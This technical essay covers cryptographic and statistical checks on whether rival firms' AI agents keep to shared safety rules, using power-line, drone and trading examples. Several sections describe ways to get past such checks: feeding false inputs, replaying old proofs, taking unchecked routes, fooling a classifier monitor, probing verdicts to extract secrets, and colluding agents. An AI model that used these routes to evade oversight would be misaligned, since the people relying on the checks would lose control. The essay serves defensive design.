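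P(X and Y) ≤ min(P(X), P(Y))

P(X or Y) ≤ P(X) + P(Y)

The chance of a leak from A is at most min(0.9, 0.1) = 0.1. Adding the 0.2 for B gives a total of at most 0.3. If the three events were independent, the total would be 0.09 + 0.2 − 0.018 = 0.272. A monitor that blocks at 30% would therefore stop the message if it used the worst-case calculation but allow it if it assumed independence.

Errors by AI models are often not independent. A tool that misses a name in a document may well miss it again, so running it twice can leave the risk unchanged. Two models trained on similar data may also make the same errors. The worst-case bound holds however the errors are related.

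The exact calculation covers every combination of true and false facts, and the number of combinations doubles with each new fact. Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore track only the probabilities of single facts and pairs of facts. They prove that this approximation can overstate the worst-case risk but never understate it. On recorded actions from two sets of agent tasks, the method averaged 0.2 to 0.3 seconds. It blocked every action whose exact worst-case risk exceeded the limit, and at least 98% of the actions it blocked were over the limit. A simpler monitor, which rounded each probability to yes or no before applying the rule, missed up to 30% of the actions it should have blocked.

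These results show that the method calculates the bound accurately, but not that it prevents real leaks, because Solko-Breslin and colleagues generated the classifier's probabilities and the tool's failure rates at random.

The error rates would come from tests. Suppose a model judges 300 dangerous delivery schedules and recognises all of them. A standard statistical formula gives 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1% of dangerous schedules like those in the test. If it approves five schedules, the chance that at least one is a dangerous schedule it missed is at most 5%. After a hundred schedules, the bound reaches 100% and is useless. Solko-Breslin and colleagues report the same problem with long sequences of actions, where the bound can approach 100% even if each risk is tiny.

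The calculation also assumes that an attacker cannot change the error rates. Solko-Breslin and colleagues say this is reasonable if the classifier reads only trusted inputs or is itself robust to manipulation. Neither condition is guaranteed when a rival supplies the inputs. The jump from 2% to at least 57% in Duddu and He's leakage tests shows how much an attack can raise a rate measured on ordinary inputs. If a courier finds a description that always fools the model, the miss rate for that description is 100%, regardless of the rate measured in testing.

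Fixed limits, like the budget caps in NDAI agreements, would restrict the damage from a wrong verdict. The courier and the pharmacy could agree that no parcel marked as medicine may be more than a day late, and have an ordinary program enforce this before the case reaches the model. The model could still forbid a shorter delay but never approve a longer one. A misleading description might still lead the model to approve a dangerous delay of a few hours, so the firms would have to base the limit on how much harm a wrong verdict could do.

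## How is a passed check tied to real data and real actions?

Suppose company C enters 20 megawatts in the joint check and then draws 40. The other two companies enter 40 and 35 and keep to those figures. The check computes a total of 95 and returns "safe", but the line carries 115. Every proof and signature is valid, but nothing tied C's figure to the power its factory would draw.

A verdict can also fail to match reality if a company reuses an old proof, acts after the situation has changed, takes power by a route that nobody checks, or leaves the protocol halfway through.

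### False inputs

Gopalakrishna calls the problem of false inputs the source-integrity gap. A range proof shows that a committed number is within a limit, but not that it matches the number in the *system of record*, the database or instrument that an organisation treats as authoritative. Gopalakrishna considers this gap, rather than the computation needed to make proofs, the main limitation of enforcing rules on agents with cryptography. Of the five other systems in the paper's comparison, four do not address the gap and one relies on a trusted recorder.

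The paper gives two ways to narrow the gap. In the preferred one, the prover runs next to the system of record, and the source signs the commitment. The agent never holds the value, so it cannot substitute another. In the other, the source gives the agent the value and a signature, and the agent's side makes the proof. That agent sees the value, but other agents still do not. Gopalakrishna says this version needs no changes to the source system, which seems optimistic because few databases sign what they return.

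Both arrangements suit a single firm in which the trading desk's agent does not control the order database. In the power line case, company C owns the agent, the prover and the database, so a signature from the database would not reassure A or B. They need one from something that C does not control.

### Proving which program read the value

Trusted hardware can take away some of C's control. Gopalakrishna combines a range proof with an attestation from the chip and ties each to the other. Otherwise, a cheat could pair a genuine attestation from one run with a proof from another.

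1. The gateway issues a *nonce*, a random number for one-time use.
2. A program in a trusted execution environment reads the value from the source and commits to it.
3. The program obtains an attestation that includes a hash of the commitment, the rule and its version, the nonce and the action concerned.
4. The program makes the range proof, and includes a hash of the attestation in the data from which it calculates the challenge.

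The attestation is valid only with its own commitment, and the proof is valid only with that attestation. The attestation and proof must also use the same nonce, or an attacker could pair a fresh attestation with an old proof that was still valid. The governance team that signs the rules also signs the hash of the only program allowed to make the proof, so a compromised agent can't substitute its own prover.

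So far, Gopalakrishna has tested this only against a mock authority, a piece of software that stands in for the chip. Its signing key comes from a public seed, so anyone could forge its attestations, and Gopalakrishna says that it provides no security. The tests show that the steps work together and that the gateway rejects a mismatch at each one. They also exposed a problem in an early version. The prover always included an attestation, but the gateway expected one only if a registered rule required it, so every proof failed where no such rule existed. The gateway now uses the contents of each message to decide whether to expect an attestation, but a verifier that ignores attestations still can't check a proof that depends on one.

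Real hardware will add overhead that Gopalakrishna has not measured. An attestation takes up several kilobytes, far more than the proof. Each rebuild of the prover changes its hash, so the governance team must register the new one. Attestation keys can also be stolen, as the physical attacks of 2025 showed, and a thief could then vouch for readings that never took place.

Even a sound chip confirms only which program made the commitment, not what data the program received. Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, for example, have no network connection of their own, so all their data passes through a host computer that C may control. Gopalakrishna proposes running an encrypted connection from the source directly into the enclave. The program that the chip measures must include the information that identifies the true source, since otherwise the host could redirect the connection to a fake source. If the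 source requires a password, only an enclave that has passed attestation should receive it. The host could then delay or block the data, but not read or change it. Gopalakrishna has specified this connection but not yet built it.

### Signed meter readings

The source at the other end of that connection must still supply a true number. For the power line, the source could be an electricity meter that the grid operator installs and seals, with its own signing key. But a meter can sign only measurements of power already drawn. The companies are checking plans for the next hour, and no device can certify that C intends to draw 20 megawatts.

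The meter can show afterwards whether C kept to its plan. Suppose C publishes a Pedersen commitment P to its planned draw p, and after the hour the meter signs a commitment M to the highest draw it measured, m. Anyone can subtract one from the other:

P − M = (p − m)G + (r − s)H,

where r and s are the blinding factors. The meter gives s to C, so C can make a range proof that p − m is not negative. If C planned 20 and drew at most 18, the proof works and its rivals learn neither number. If it drew 40, the difference is −20 and C cannot make a valid proof.

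C could still run a cable around its meter. The grid operator can detect this with its own meter on the shared line, because the factories' readings at any moment should add up to the line's total, apart from losses in the wires. If the factories' meters show 95 megawatts and the line is carrying 115, then 20 megawatts are bypassing the meters. The operator can't tell from the difference which factory is taking the power, so someone has to inspect the sites.

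By then, the line may already have failed. A sealed limiter on C's connection would act sooner. If the limiter took its setting from the committed plan, C could not enter 20 and then draw 40.

Signed readings can also be false even when nobody has tampered with the inside of the device. A satellite-navigation receiver on a drone calculates its position from radio signals, and an attacker can broadcast fake ones. The receiver will then put a genuine signature on the wrong position. An independent measurement, such as radar, could expose the error.

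### Evidence from many records

Many claims can't be checked with a single meter. Kleppmann gives the example of a company that says it makes steel with a low-carbon process. Testing a sample of the steel may reveal the process, but not the emissions from producing the hydrogen and electricity used to make it. CCTI, which announced its launch on its website in November 2026, plans to prove such claims by combining records from several sources.

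One source of data is the company's bank. Normally, a customer could alter its own copy of an online banking session, because the customer and the bank hold the same encryption keys. The tool TLSNotary prevents this by having another party hold part of the customer's key during the session. The company could then link each payment to an invoice with product and emissions data. According to Kleppmann, it could prove this way that it bought a lot of green hydrogen and renewable electricity but no coke, the coal-based fuel of blast furnaces. The proof could also use signed sensor data, the signatures that mail servers add to emails, and digital certificates from inspectors. A single zero-knowledge proof would show that the conclusion follows from these records without disclosing them.

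Records are better evidence that something happened than that it did not. Payment records support the claim "no coke" only if they cover every account the company pays from and nobody supplied coke without a recorded payment. Kleppmann mentions that the company must also prove it is not reselling another producer's steel.

Kleppmann and a doctoral student have worked on a simpler case. Their *Emission Impossible* paper shows how a data centre could prove to each customer the emissions from that customer's computing. It counts only emissions from electricity, excluding sources such as hardware manufacturing. CCTI wants to extend the approach to other industries, and Kleppmann plans to use prototype agents to measure how much such proofs help the agents reach agreements. ARIA also funds a team at Matta that will provide manufacturing data for others to use. None of these plans mentions a joint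 safety rule, but the power line needs the same link between a proof and a meter.

### Old proofs and borrowed proofs

An agent can also reuse a valid proof where it doesn't apply. Suppose C proves at two o'clock that its draw is within its budget, and saves the proof. At three o'clock it exceeds the budget and sends the old proof again. The proof is still mathematically valid, so the verifier needs a way to tell that it is old.

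A nonce solves this. The verifier sends a new one with each request, and the prover must hash it into the challenge. In the earlier Schnorr proof, where the secret was 8, a challenge of 5 led to the answer 43. If the new nonce makes the challenge 6, the correct answer is 51, and the saved 43 fails. C would need the secret to calculate a new answer, and no suitable secret exists for a false statement.

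Each of the other details that Gopalakrishna's prover includes in the hash prevents a different substitution. Without a reference to the action, a trader could use a proof about a small order to get a large one approved. Without the agents' identities, C could present a proof that B made. Without the rule's version, a proof made under an old limit of 120 megawatts would still pass after the operator lowered the limit to 100. The gateway must also record which nonces it has used, or an agent could carry out the same approved action twice.

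Including the version means that every rule change invalidates proofs made under the old version, so the parties need a plan for the changeover.

Rival companies may have no gateway that they all trust to choose the nonce. Each can instead contribute a random number, and they can use a hash of all the numbers as the nonce. As long as at least one company chooses its number honestly, the others cannot make the hash match an old nonce.

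### Changes between the check and the action

Suppose the three companies are drawing 80 megawatts in total, and A and B each ask for 15 more at the same time. Each check adds 15 to 80, gets 95 and passes. The line then carries 110 megawatts. Both checks were correct for a total of 80, but that total was out of date as soon as either company acted.

Treating each pass as a reservation fixes this. When A passes, the recorded total becomes 95, even though A has not yet drawn the extra power. B's check then adds 15 to 95, gets 110 and fails. The system must handle requests one at a time, as Muruaga's gateway does for forbidden pairs. The total can stay secret if the companies hold it as secret shares. Each joint computation then returns an answer and new shares of the total, which increases only if the request passes.

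Gopalakrishna notes that many copies of the gateway can verify proofs in parallel, because each proof can be checked on its own. This works for a limit on one order but not for a cap on a total, since two copies could approve A and B against the same 80 megawatts. To enforce the cap, the copies would have to update one shared record. The gateway's audit log already puts its entries in a single sequence, so it could also hold a commitment to the running total.

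The drone standard ASTM F3548 prevents the same error by requiring suppliers to have the current version of every overlapping plan. If two suppliers register at once, the later one has an outdated version and must try again.

Reservations also have to end safely. A company reducing its draw should release the capacity only after its meter shows the lower figure, since otherwise another company could start using megawatts that are not yet free. Reservations should also expire, so that nobody can hold capacity indefinitely, and the limiter must enforce the expiry.

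The positions of moving craft also go out of date while the check runs. If two drones can approach each other at 1.6 kilometres per minute and the check takes 30 seconds, they may be 0.8 kilometres closer by the time the answer arrives. To stay 3 kilometres apart, they must check for a distance of at least 3.8 kilometres.

### Actions that skip the check

A check has no effect on an agent that never asks for one. Gopalakrishna therefore requires the software that carries out actions to refuse by default, rejecting any request without a valid proof. The test system rejected an order sent without a proof. It also applied the same check to orders from two different agent protocols and recorded them in the same ledger, so an agent could not avoid the limit by switching protocols.

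This protection covers only orders that pass through the checking software. The proofs do not constrain an order that the trading agent places with a password for the exchange's website, or one that an employee places by phone. The firm has to find every route that bypasses the software, close it and test that it is closed. Gopalakrishna ran this kind of test on the network around the prover and confirmed that connections failed with the isolation rule in force and succeeded without it.

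Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gives similar interim advice, according to Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*. It tells organisations to run every agent in a sandbox, a restricted environment that controls what the agent can communicate with, and to make it easy for outsiders to trace an agent's activity back to the organisation responsible. This traceability would help if an agent found an unchecked route.

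When several companies share a rule, each can close its own routes around the check but cannot easily confirm that the others have done so. The power line is an easier case because all the power passes through connections that the grid operator can control. Drones have no equivalent, so a drone operator that ignores the check can take off anyway, and the others can only detect the drone and keep away from it.

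### When a party stops midway

Cryptographers proved in the 1980s that if half or more of the parties may cheat, no protocol can in general stop one of them from reading the answer and leaving before the others receive it.

Some protocols at least identify who left, a property called *identifiable abort*. In one approach, each party posts signed messages where all the others can see them, with zero-knowledge proofs that it followed the instructions. The others can then tell who is responsible for a missing or invalid message. If the companies exchanged messages only in private, B could say that C sent nothing, C could say that B was lying, and A could not tell who was right. But even when everyone can see the messages, A and B cannot tell from them whether C sabotaged the check or lost its connection.

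Once the remaining companies know which one left, they can continue the check without it. If C's connection can carry at most 25 megawatts, A and B can assume that C will draw all 25 and check their own plans against the remaining 75. Their draws of 40 and 35 add up to exactly 75, so they fit. But on a day when A and B want more than 75 megawatts between them, C could secure its full 25 by leaving, so the companies need to agree on a penalty for abandoning a check.

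The default action when no answer arrives must be safe. Refusing a request for more power leaves every factory at a level that has already passed a check, but cutting off a factory's existing supply might damage its equipment. Gopalakrishna leaves open whether a failed proof should lead to an automatic refusal or a human decision. Professional Security reports that the NCSC advises that owners should always be able to halt an agent immediately. Halting is a sensible default for an agent that buys components, but a winged drone would crash if its controller halted in flight.

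Two converging drones need a default that moves them apart. Their operators should agree on an escape manoeuvre in advance and check it jointly, because drones that dodge independently may collide. Suppose the agreed manoeuvre is for both to turn right, which takes 30 seconds and may bring them 0.8 kilometres closer. To stay at least 3 kilometres apart, they must start turning while they are still 3.8 kilometres apart. If they begin 5 kilometres apart and approach at 1.6 kilometres per minute, they reach that point after 45 seconds. They turn then unless both have received "safe".

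The same manoeuvre then covers a negative answer, an abort and a broken radio link. But one drone may receive "safe" and fly on while the other receives nothing. A drone that left the protocol on purpose may also not turn. The operators should therefore choose a manoeuvre that keeps the drones far enough apart even if only one of them carries it out.

### What cryptography cannot close

Replay is the only one of these gaps that cryptography can close almost entirely by itself. The others also need equipment, inspection or penalties.

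| Gap | What cryptography can do | What else is needed |
|---|---|---|
| False data | Tie a value to the device and program that supplied it | Accurate, sealed instruments and inspections |
| A plan that a company does not follow | Compare the plan with a later reading in private | A meter, and a limiter to prevent the excess |
| An old or borrowed proof | Reject it | A reliable record of used nonces |
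| An out-of-date total | Keep a secret running total of reservations | One agreed order of requests, and equipment that obeys the result |
| An unchecked route | Reject requests without proofs | Control of every route, or detection |
| A party that leaves | Identify it | A safe fallback and a penalty |

Penalties require evidence of what an agent did. A draft specification on the website of the IETF, which develops internet standards, describes signed receipts that record an agent's action, the person or organisation it acted for, and the rule that applied. According to the draft, a receipt does not establish that the inputs were true or complete, or that the action had any real-world effect. A second draft on the same site is meant to produce evidence that could withstand scrutiny from regulators, courts and insurers. It would have an independent party keep the records, because an agent's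 operator can alter its own logs. Both drafts are individual proposals, not adopted standards.

Large penalties can partly make up for infrequent inspections. Suppose C gains £2,000 each hour that it secretly draws an extra 20 megawatts, and inspectors check one hour in fifty. The fine would have to exceed £100,000 for cheating to lose C money on average. Such a fine might deter a manufacturer with a valuable factory, but a small drone operator could go bankrupt without paying it, and fining an operator after a collision doesn't reverse the harm.

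## What does a yes or no answer still reveal?

Even if every meter is accurate, every company follows the protocol, and the three companies on the power line learn only "safe" or "unsafe", that answer still carries information about their draws. *Output leakage* is what someone can infer from the agreed answer, while *protocol leakage* is what they can infer from the messages the parties exchange to compute it. A security proof rules out only protocol leakage, because it shows that taking part reveals no more than the answer does. Zinkus, Cao and Green (2023) point out in *McFIL* that the answers can reveal a secret completely without contradicting the proof.

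*BlindStep* (2026), a protocol for joint reasoning over private data, hides the intermediate results and uses a public list to set out what each party may see at the end. One option is to show nobody the result and pass it straight to another secure computation. That would not help much on the power line, because even if the verdict went only to the limiter on company C's connection, C would discover it by trying to draw the power.

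### Finding a secret total in seven answers

Companies A and B plan to draw 40 and 35 megawatts. C wants to know their total, T, so it runs the check repeatedly with different entries. An entry of c passes exactly when T is at most 100 − c. If C knows only that T is a whole number from 0 to 100, its best first entry is 50, which splits the possibilities almost in half.

| C's entry | Verdict | Possible totals for A and B |
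|---|---|---|
| 50 | Unsafe | 51 to 100 |
| 25 | Safe | 51 to 75 |
| 37 | Unsafe | 64 to 75 |
| 31 | Unsafe | 70 to 75 |
| 28 | Unsafe | 73 to 75 |
| 26 | Unsafe | 75 |

An entry of 25 passes and 26 fails, so the total is 75. C never needs more than seven yes or no answers, because seven can distinguish 2⁷ = 128 possibilities and there are only 101.

If only two companies shared the line, T would be the other company's exact draw. With three, B's draw partly hides A's. Suppose C knows that each factory draws at most 50 megawatts. A total of 75 then means that A draws between 25 and 50, and C's chance of guessing the exact figure rises only from 1 in 51 to 1 in 26. If B joins C, however, they can subtract B's 35 from 75 to get A's exact draw. *Optimal Accuracy-Privacy Trade-Off for Secure Multi-Party Computations* (2018) studies such inferences by dividing the parties into attackers, targets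 and everyone else. For weighted sums of three parties' numbers, *Scalable Information-Flow Analysis of Secure Three-Party Affine Computations* (2019) gives a formula for how uncertain the attacker remains.

Other rules leak information faster or slower. If a rule forbids a pair of actions, a company can claim, truthfully or not, that its agent took one of them, and a single answer then reveals whether the other company's agent took the second.

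If two drones must stay 3 kilometres apart, a firm can enter false positions for its own drone until one comes back "unsafe". The other drone's planned position is then within 3 kilometres of that point. Moving the entry 6 kilometres in any direction always makes it safe again, and 13 answers locate the boundary in that direction to within a metre. Three directions give three points on a circle around the other drone, so the firm can calculate the circle's centre, and thus the drone's planned position, from 39 answers after the first "unsafe".

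An agent can learn a lot this way without meaning to. If C's agent wants 40 megawatts, it might ask for 40, then 30, then 25. If only the last request passes, the agent knows that A and B together draw between 71 and 75 megawatts.

McFIL, the tool that Zinkus and colleagues built, finds these attacks automatically from a description of the rule as a circuit. At each step, it looks for an entry that will eliminate many candidates whatever the answer is. Given a comparison of two 32-bit numbers, it produced roughly the halving strategy, which needs 32 answers. For the other functions they tested, it either recovered the secret completely or reduced the candidates by many orders of magnitude. Owners could run McFIL on a proposed safety rule before agreeing to it. If the tool stops finding useful entries while many candidates remain, that is some evidence that the rule leaks little.

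### Making the attack harder

The companies could limit the number of questions. After one answer, C still has at least 50 possible totals, and after three it has at least 12. *P²RAG* (2026), a system for searching private documents, suggests giving each user a leakage budget and refusing further queries when it is nearly used up. But Zinkus and colleagues warn that several colluding parties can share the questions between them. C can also spread its questions over time. If A and B draw steady amounts, C can ask one question an hour and find the total within seven hours.

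Commitments limit repeated questions, because C can't try seven entries for the same hour if it has to commit to one. It could still overstate its plan, because the meter only shows whether it drew too much. Charging for reserved capacity would discourage this, but a failed request reserves nothing, so the companies would have to charge for failed requests too. That would also penalise honest agents that asked for too much.

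Another option is to combine several checks into one answer, such as whether all 24 hours of tomorrow's plan are safe. But C can still test a single hour by entering 0 for the other 23, as long as A and B stay within the limit by themselves in those hours. Another drawback is that an honest company that gets the answer "unsafe" no longer knows which hour to change.

For the power line, the simplest remedy may be to accept only multiples of 10 megawatts. C could then find that 20 passes and 30 fails, but it would learn only that A and B draw between 71 and 80. A company that needs 21 megawatts would have to reserve 30.

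### Refusing questions that reveal too much

A company can also refuse a check if the answer might reveal too much. *Knowledge-Oriented Secure Multiparty Computation* (Mardziel, Hicks and colleagues, 2012) lets each party set a *knowledge threshold*, the highest probability that another party may assign to any possible value of its secret. Its method, belief tracking, estimates what each party believes about the others' secrets and updates the estimate after every answer.

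Suppose A and B set a threshold of 5% for C's chance of guessing their total, and C initially considers all 101 totals equally likely. An entry of 50 leaves at least 50 possibilities whatever the answer, so C's best guess has at most a 2% chance of being right. The next entry, 25, raises this to 4%. The third, 37, would leave 12 or 13 possibilities and raise it to about 8%, so A and B refuse to answer. C has learned only that the total is between 51 and 75.

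A refusal can reveal the answer. In an example from Mardziel and colleagues, the secret is a number from 0 to 9 and the question is whether it is at least 7. "No" would leave seven possibilities and "yes" would leave three. If the owner wants to keep the asker's chance of guessing the number at or below 20%, only "yes" reveals too much. But if the owner refused only when the true answer was "yes", the refusal would mean "yes". The owner therefore refuses whenever any possible answer would exceed the threshold, whatever the secret is, so the refusal reveals nothing about it.

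The power-line example assumed that A and B can see what C enters. In a multiparty computation they can't, and how much the answer reveals depends on the entry. If C enters 100 and passes, for instance, it knows that A and B are drawing nothing. Mardziel and colleagues offer two solutions:

- *Belief sets.* Each party considers every entry that the others might make, and refuses if any of them would reveal too much. This method would always refuse the power-line check, because C might enter 100.
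- *Tracking inside the computation.* The secure computation uses the real entries to decide who may have the answer. Each party receives either the answer or a refusal, and can't see what the others received.

In one of their tests, three people with fortunes of $10 million to $100 million ask whether the first is the richest. Belief sets would rule out the question at any threshold below 100%, because the first person might have exactly $10 million, and a "yes" would then reveal both other fortunes. Tracking beliefs inside the secure computation would allow the question in at least three-quarters of cases at a threshold of about 6%. But Mardziel and colleagues only simulated this method, and they leave open whether it is practical, since belief tracking and secure computation are each orders of magnitude slower than an ordinary calculation. *Dynamic Enforcement of Knowledge-based Security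 Policies* (Mardziel, Magill and colleagues, 2011) had made tracking faster for a single secret by using approximations that never underestimate what the questioner knows.

Changing the question can also reduce what the answer reveals. Another test checks whether three numbers from 1 to 100 are all within w of their average. If w is 0, "yes" reveals all three numbers to everyone. If w is 16, nobody can ever guess another's number with more than 5% confidence.

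Under belief tracking, an agent checking a safety rule must treat a refusal as "unsafe", so C could lose power that the line has available. The method also assumes that the parties are semi-honest, that they do not collude and that their secrets do not change between questions. It needs a good estimate of what the parties already know. If C hears from a supplier that B's factory is closed, the estimate is wrong and A's threshold no longer protects A.

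### Adding noise to the total

Differential privacy makes the answer partly random, so that it depends only slightly on any one party's data. A check is ε-differentially private if, for any two sets of draws D and D′ that differ in one company's figure,

P(answer given D) ≤ e^ε · P(answer given D′).

A smaller ε gives more privacy. With ε = 1, changing one company's draw can multiply the probability of "safe" by at most e (about 2.7).

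The standard method adds random noise from a Laplace distribution, which is centred on zero. The noise has a scale of Δ/ε, where Δ is the most that one company can change the total. If each draw can vary by 50 megawatts and ε is 1, the scale is 50. Negative noise could make an overloaded line look safe, so the companies also need a safety margin, m. They accept a plan only if the noisy total is at most 100 − m. When the true total is right at the limit, the chance of a pass is

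½ · e^(−m/50).

To hold this to 0.001, they need m = 50 × ln 500, or about 311 megawatts, which is more than three times the line's capacity. The check would then reject an empty line more than 99% of the time.

Better noise would not fix this. Suppose draws of 50, 50 and 1 megawatts are unsafe, and the check returns "safe" for them with probability 0.001. Changing each of the first two draws to 0 can multiply that probability by at most e, so it rises to at most 0.0074. Any check with this privacy level and error rate must therefore reject a line carrying 1 megawatt at least 99% of the time.

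Noise works much better with many small agents. If a thousand car chargers each draw at most 0.1 megawatts, the noise scale is 0.1 and the margin is 0.62 megawatts, less than 1% of the line's capacity. A little noise hides each charger because it has little effect on the total. Hiding a large factory takes much more noise because its draw makes up most of the total.

Some rules allow no false passes at all. Muñoz Medina, Syed and colleagues (2020), in *Private Optimization Without Constraint Violations*, study plans whose limits depend on private data, such as the amount of a drug that each hospital needs. On the power line, the private limit would be the capacity that A and B leave for C. Their method lowers this limit by

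s = (Δ/ε) · ln(m(e^ε − 1)/δ + 1)

and then adds noise between −s and s, so the published limit never exceeds the true one. Here m is the number of limits, and δ is a small allowance for breaking the differential-privacy inequality. With one limit, Δ = 50, ε = 1 and δ = 0.001, s is about 372 megawatts. C would almost always be told that no capacity is left.

Muñoz Medina and colleagues prove that, for a single limit, no differentially private method can reduce the worst-case loss by more than a factor of eight. If δ is zero, the best method that never breaks the limit does not use the private data. For the power line, that means going back to fixed budgets.

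Other researchers have varied the method. *Differentially Private Convex Optimization with Feasibility Guarantees* (2020) accepts a small, chosen probability of breaking a constraint. *Guaranteed Feasibility in Differentially Private Linearly Constrained Convex Optimization* (2024) protects the coefficients in a rule, such as how strongly each factory's draw heats the line. *Differentially Private Linear Programming* (2025) protects both the coefficients and the limits.

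Repeated questions weaken this protection too, because noise that changes with each answer averages out. *Fresh Keys, Stale Secrets* (2026) tested several ways of disguising prices and costs in questions to a language model. Sixty simulated firms each asked 16 questions involving the same product. When the disguise changed with every question, an attacker recovered more of the numbers as the questions accumulated. When a firm reused one disguise, the attacker recovered about as much as from a single question. The companies on the power line should likewise keep the same noise until their power draws change.

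### Leaks outside the answer

The public parts of a proof can reveal secrets even when the proof itself does not. Berrang and colleagues warn that, in the extreme case, a specification or certificate might determine the secret system completely, so that anyone could reconstruct it however strong the cryptography. On a smaller scale, the certificate for the agent that may keep extra power for three hours reveals that with one hour left, the agent's next move is back to normal. Berrang and colleagues leave it to users to choose certificates that reveal little, and say that finding a systematic way to do this is an open problem.

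The time taken to make a proof can reveal what the agent was doing. Many systems for proving that a program ran correctly work through it one processor step at a time, so longer runs take more computation to prove, as *Unaligned Incentives* (2025) explains. If a company's policy does extra calculations only when orders are high, a late proof suggests that the factory is busy. *zkStruDul* (2025) notes that when hidden data decides which branch a program takes, the proof must cover every possible branch to keep the choice secret. The prover must then do the computation for all of them.

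A model's architecture is harder to hide than its weights, because the equations that the verifier checks usually depend on the architecture. Timing can also give clues about the architecture. In *NanoZK*'s tests, the proof for one part of a model was 2,016 bytes at every width from 64 to 768, and checking it took about 21 milliseconds. But the calculation before the proof took ten times as long for the widest version as for the narrowest.

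The number and timing of messages can also reveal private information. When agents search for a joint plan by trial and error, tight constraints lengthen the search and increase the number of messages. Léauté and Faltings (2014), in *Protecting Privacy through Distributed Computation in Multi-agent Decision Making*, point out that in meeting scheduling, the number of messages shows how busy people are. P²RAG's guarantee explicitly excludes the timing of queries. On the power line, a request at an unusual hour would show that some company's demand had changed. The companies can prevent this by all sending a message every hour, even if nothing has changed.

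An agent can also reveal information by correcting a message. In the decoy method of Lev Lehman and colleagues, an agent publishes the start and goal of its real route among false pairs. If some of these pairs clash with another agent's, it may have to replace them. An agent that replaces three of ten pairs reveals that the real one is among the other seven, because it would not change its real destination. The agents therefore need to choose decoys that don't clash before publishing anything.

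Verdicts can also expose a secret rule. Suppose a buyer's agent has a hidden spending limit of up to £1 million, in whole pounds. By proposing prices that halve the remaining range each time, a seller can find the exact limit from at most 20 yes or no answers. Cryptography can hide the limit during each check, but keeping it secret from a persistent seller requires restricting the questions the seller can ask.

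### Hiding who is involved

Besides its numbers, policies and rules, a company may want to hide that it is taking part. Léauté and Faltings distinguish four kinds of privacy in distributed constraint satisfaction, where agents choose values for their own variables so that all the constraints hold.

- *Agent privacy* hides the identity, and even the existence, of agents with which one shares no constraint. If a chief executive is scheduling separate meetings with a journalist and with the head of another company, the journalist could guess from the other name that a merger is planned.
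- *Topology privacy* hides which agents and decisions the constraints connect. A constraint between an airline and an airport reveals that the airline plans to fly there.
- *Constraint privacy* hides what a constraint says from agents that it does not involve, such as the times when someone is unavailable.
- *Decision privacy* hides the values that the other agents finally choose.

None of these covers what an agent can work out from its own part of the solution. For example, if a map has only two colours and neighbouring points must differ, each agent knows its neighbours' colours from its own. Léauté and Faltings call this *semi-private information* and note that any algorithm may leak it.

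Secret sharing does not automatically provide all four kinds of privacy. In one earlier method, agents use it to share lists of the complete solutions they can accept. To make its list, each agent has to know every variable in the problem, which breaks agent and topology privacy. Léauté and Faltings instead let agents communicate only if they share a constraint. When information about a distant agent has to pass through others, random codenames replace its name and possible choices, so an agent in the middle can tell that another agent is involved but not which one.

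These methods assume that agents do not pool what they learn. Tassa, Grinshpoun and Yanai (2019), in *A Privacy Preserving Collusion Secure DCOP Algorithm*, describe what they believe is the first algorithm of this kind to protect against coalitions. It searches for the solution with the lowest total cost and keeps the costs in secret shares. A multiparty computation compares each partial solution with the best solution found so far and reveals only which has the lower cost. The algorithm protects topology, constraints and decisions, apart from what Tassa and colleagues call very benign leaks about topology. It does not provide agent privacy, because every agent knows the full list of participants.

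The protection holds only if fewer than half of the agents collude. Two colluding companies would learn nothing extra from the messages in a group of five, but they might in a group of three. In tests with seven agents, adding privacy against single agents made the search about a hundred times slower, and extending that privacy to coalitions made it about a hundred times slower again. No algorithm can stop a coalition from combining its members' own secrets with the final answer, as B and C did to find A's draw.

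Colluding AI agents might also coordinate their questions. *Colosseum* (2026) uses the same kind of constraint problem to audit teams of language-model agents for collusion.

### Exposure by method

The table shows what other parties learn from a single use of each method if everyone follows the protocol. Repeated use can reveal more.

| Method | Actions | Policies | Rules | Identities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
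| Fixed budgets | Each company's ceiling | Nothing beyond the ceiling | Public | Known to the group |
| Speed limits for drones | Positions, and therefore velocities | Only what the movements suggest | Public | Known to nearby drones |
| Multiparty computation | The verdict and what it implies | Nothing beyond the verdict | Known to the group | Known to the group |
| Private monitor with a hidden rule | Whether the agent broke the rule | Nothing beyond the verdict | The rule's size, and sometimes the verdict | System and monitor know each other |
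| Range proof | That a number is within a limit | Nothing | Public | The prover is usually known |
| Zero-knowledge model checking | No particular action | Whatever the certificate implies | Public | The prover is usually known |
| Proof of inference (FlashProve) | The full question and answer | Usually the architecture, but not the weights | Checks no safety rule | The provider and the model's commitment |
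| Trusted hardware | The verdict and what it implies | Nothing beyond the verdict | Known to the group | Known to the group and the machine's operator |
| Decoy routes | Several possible routes, one of them real | Nothing beyond the routes | Public | Known to the group |
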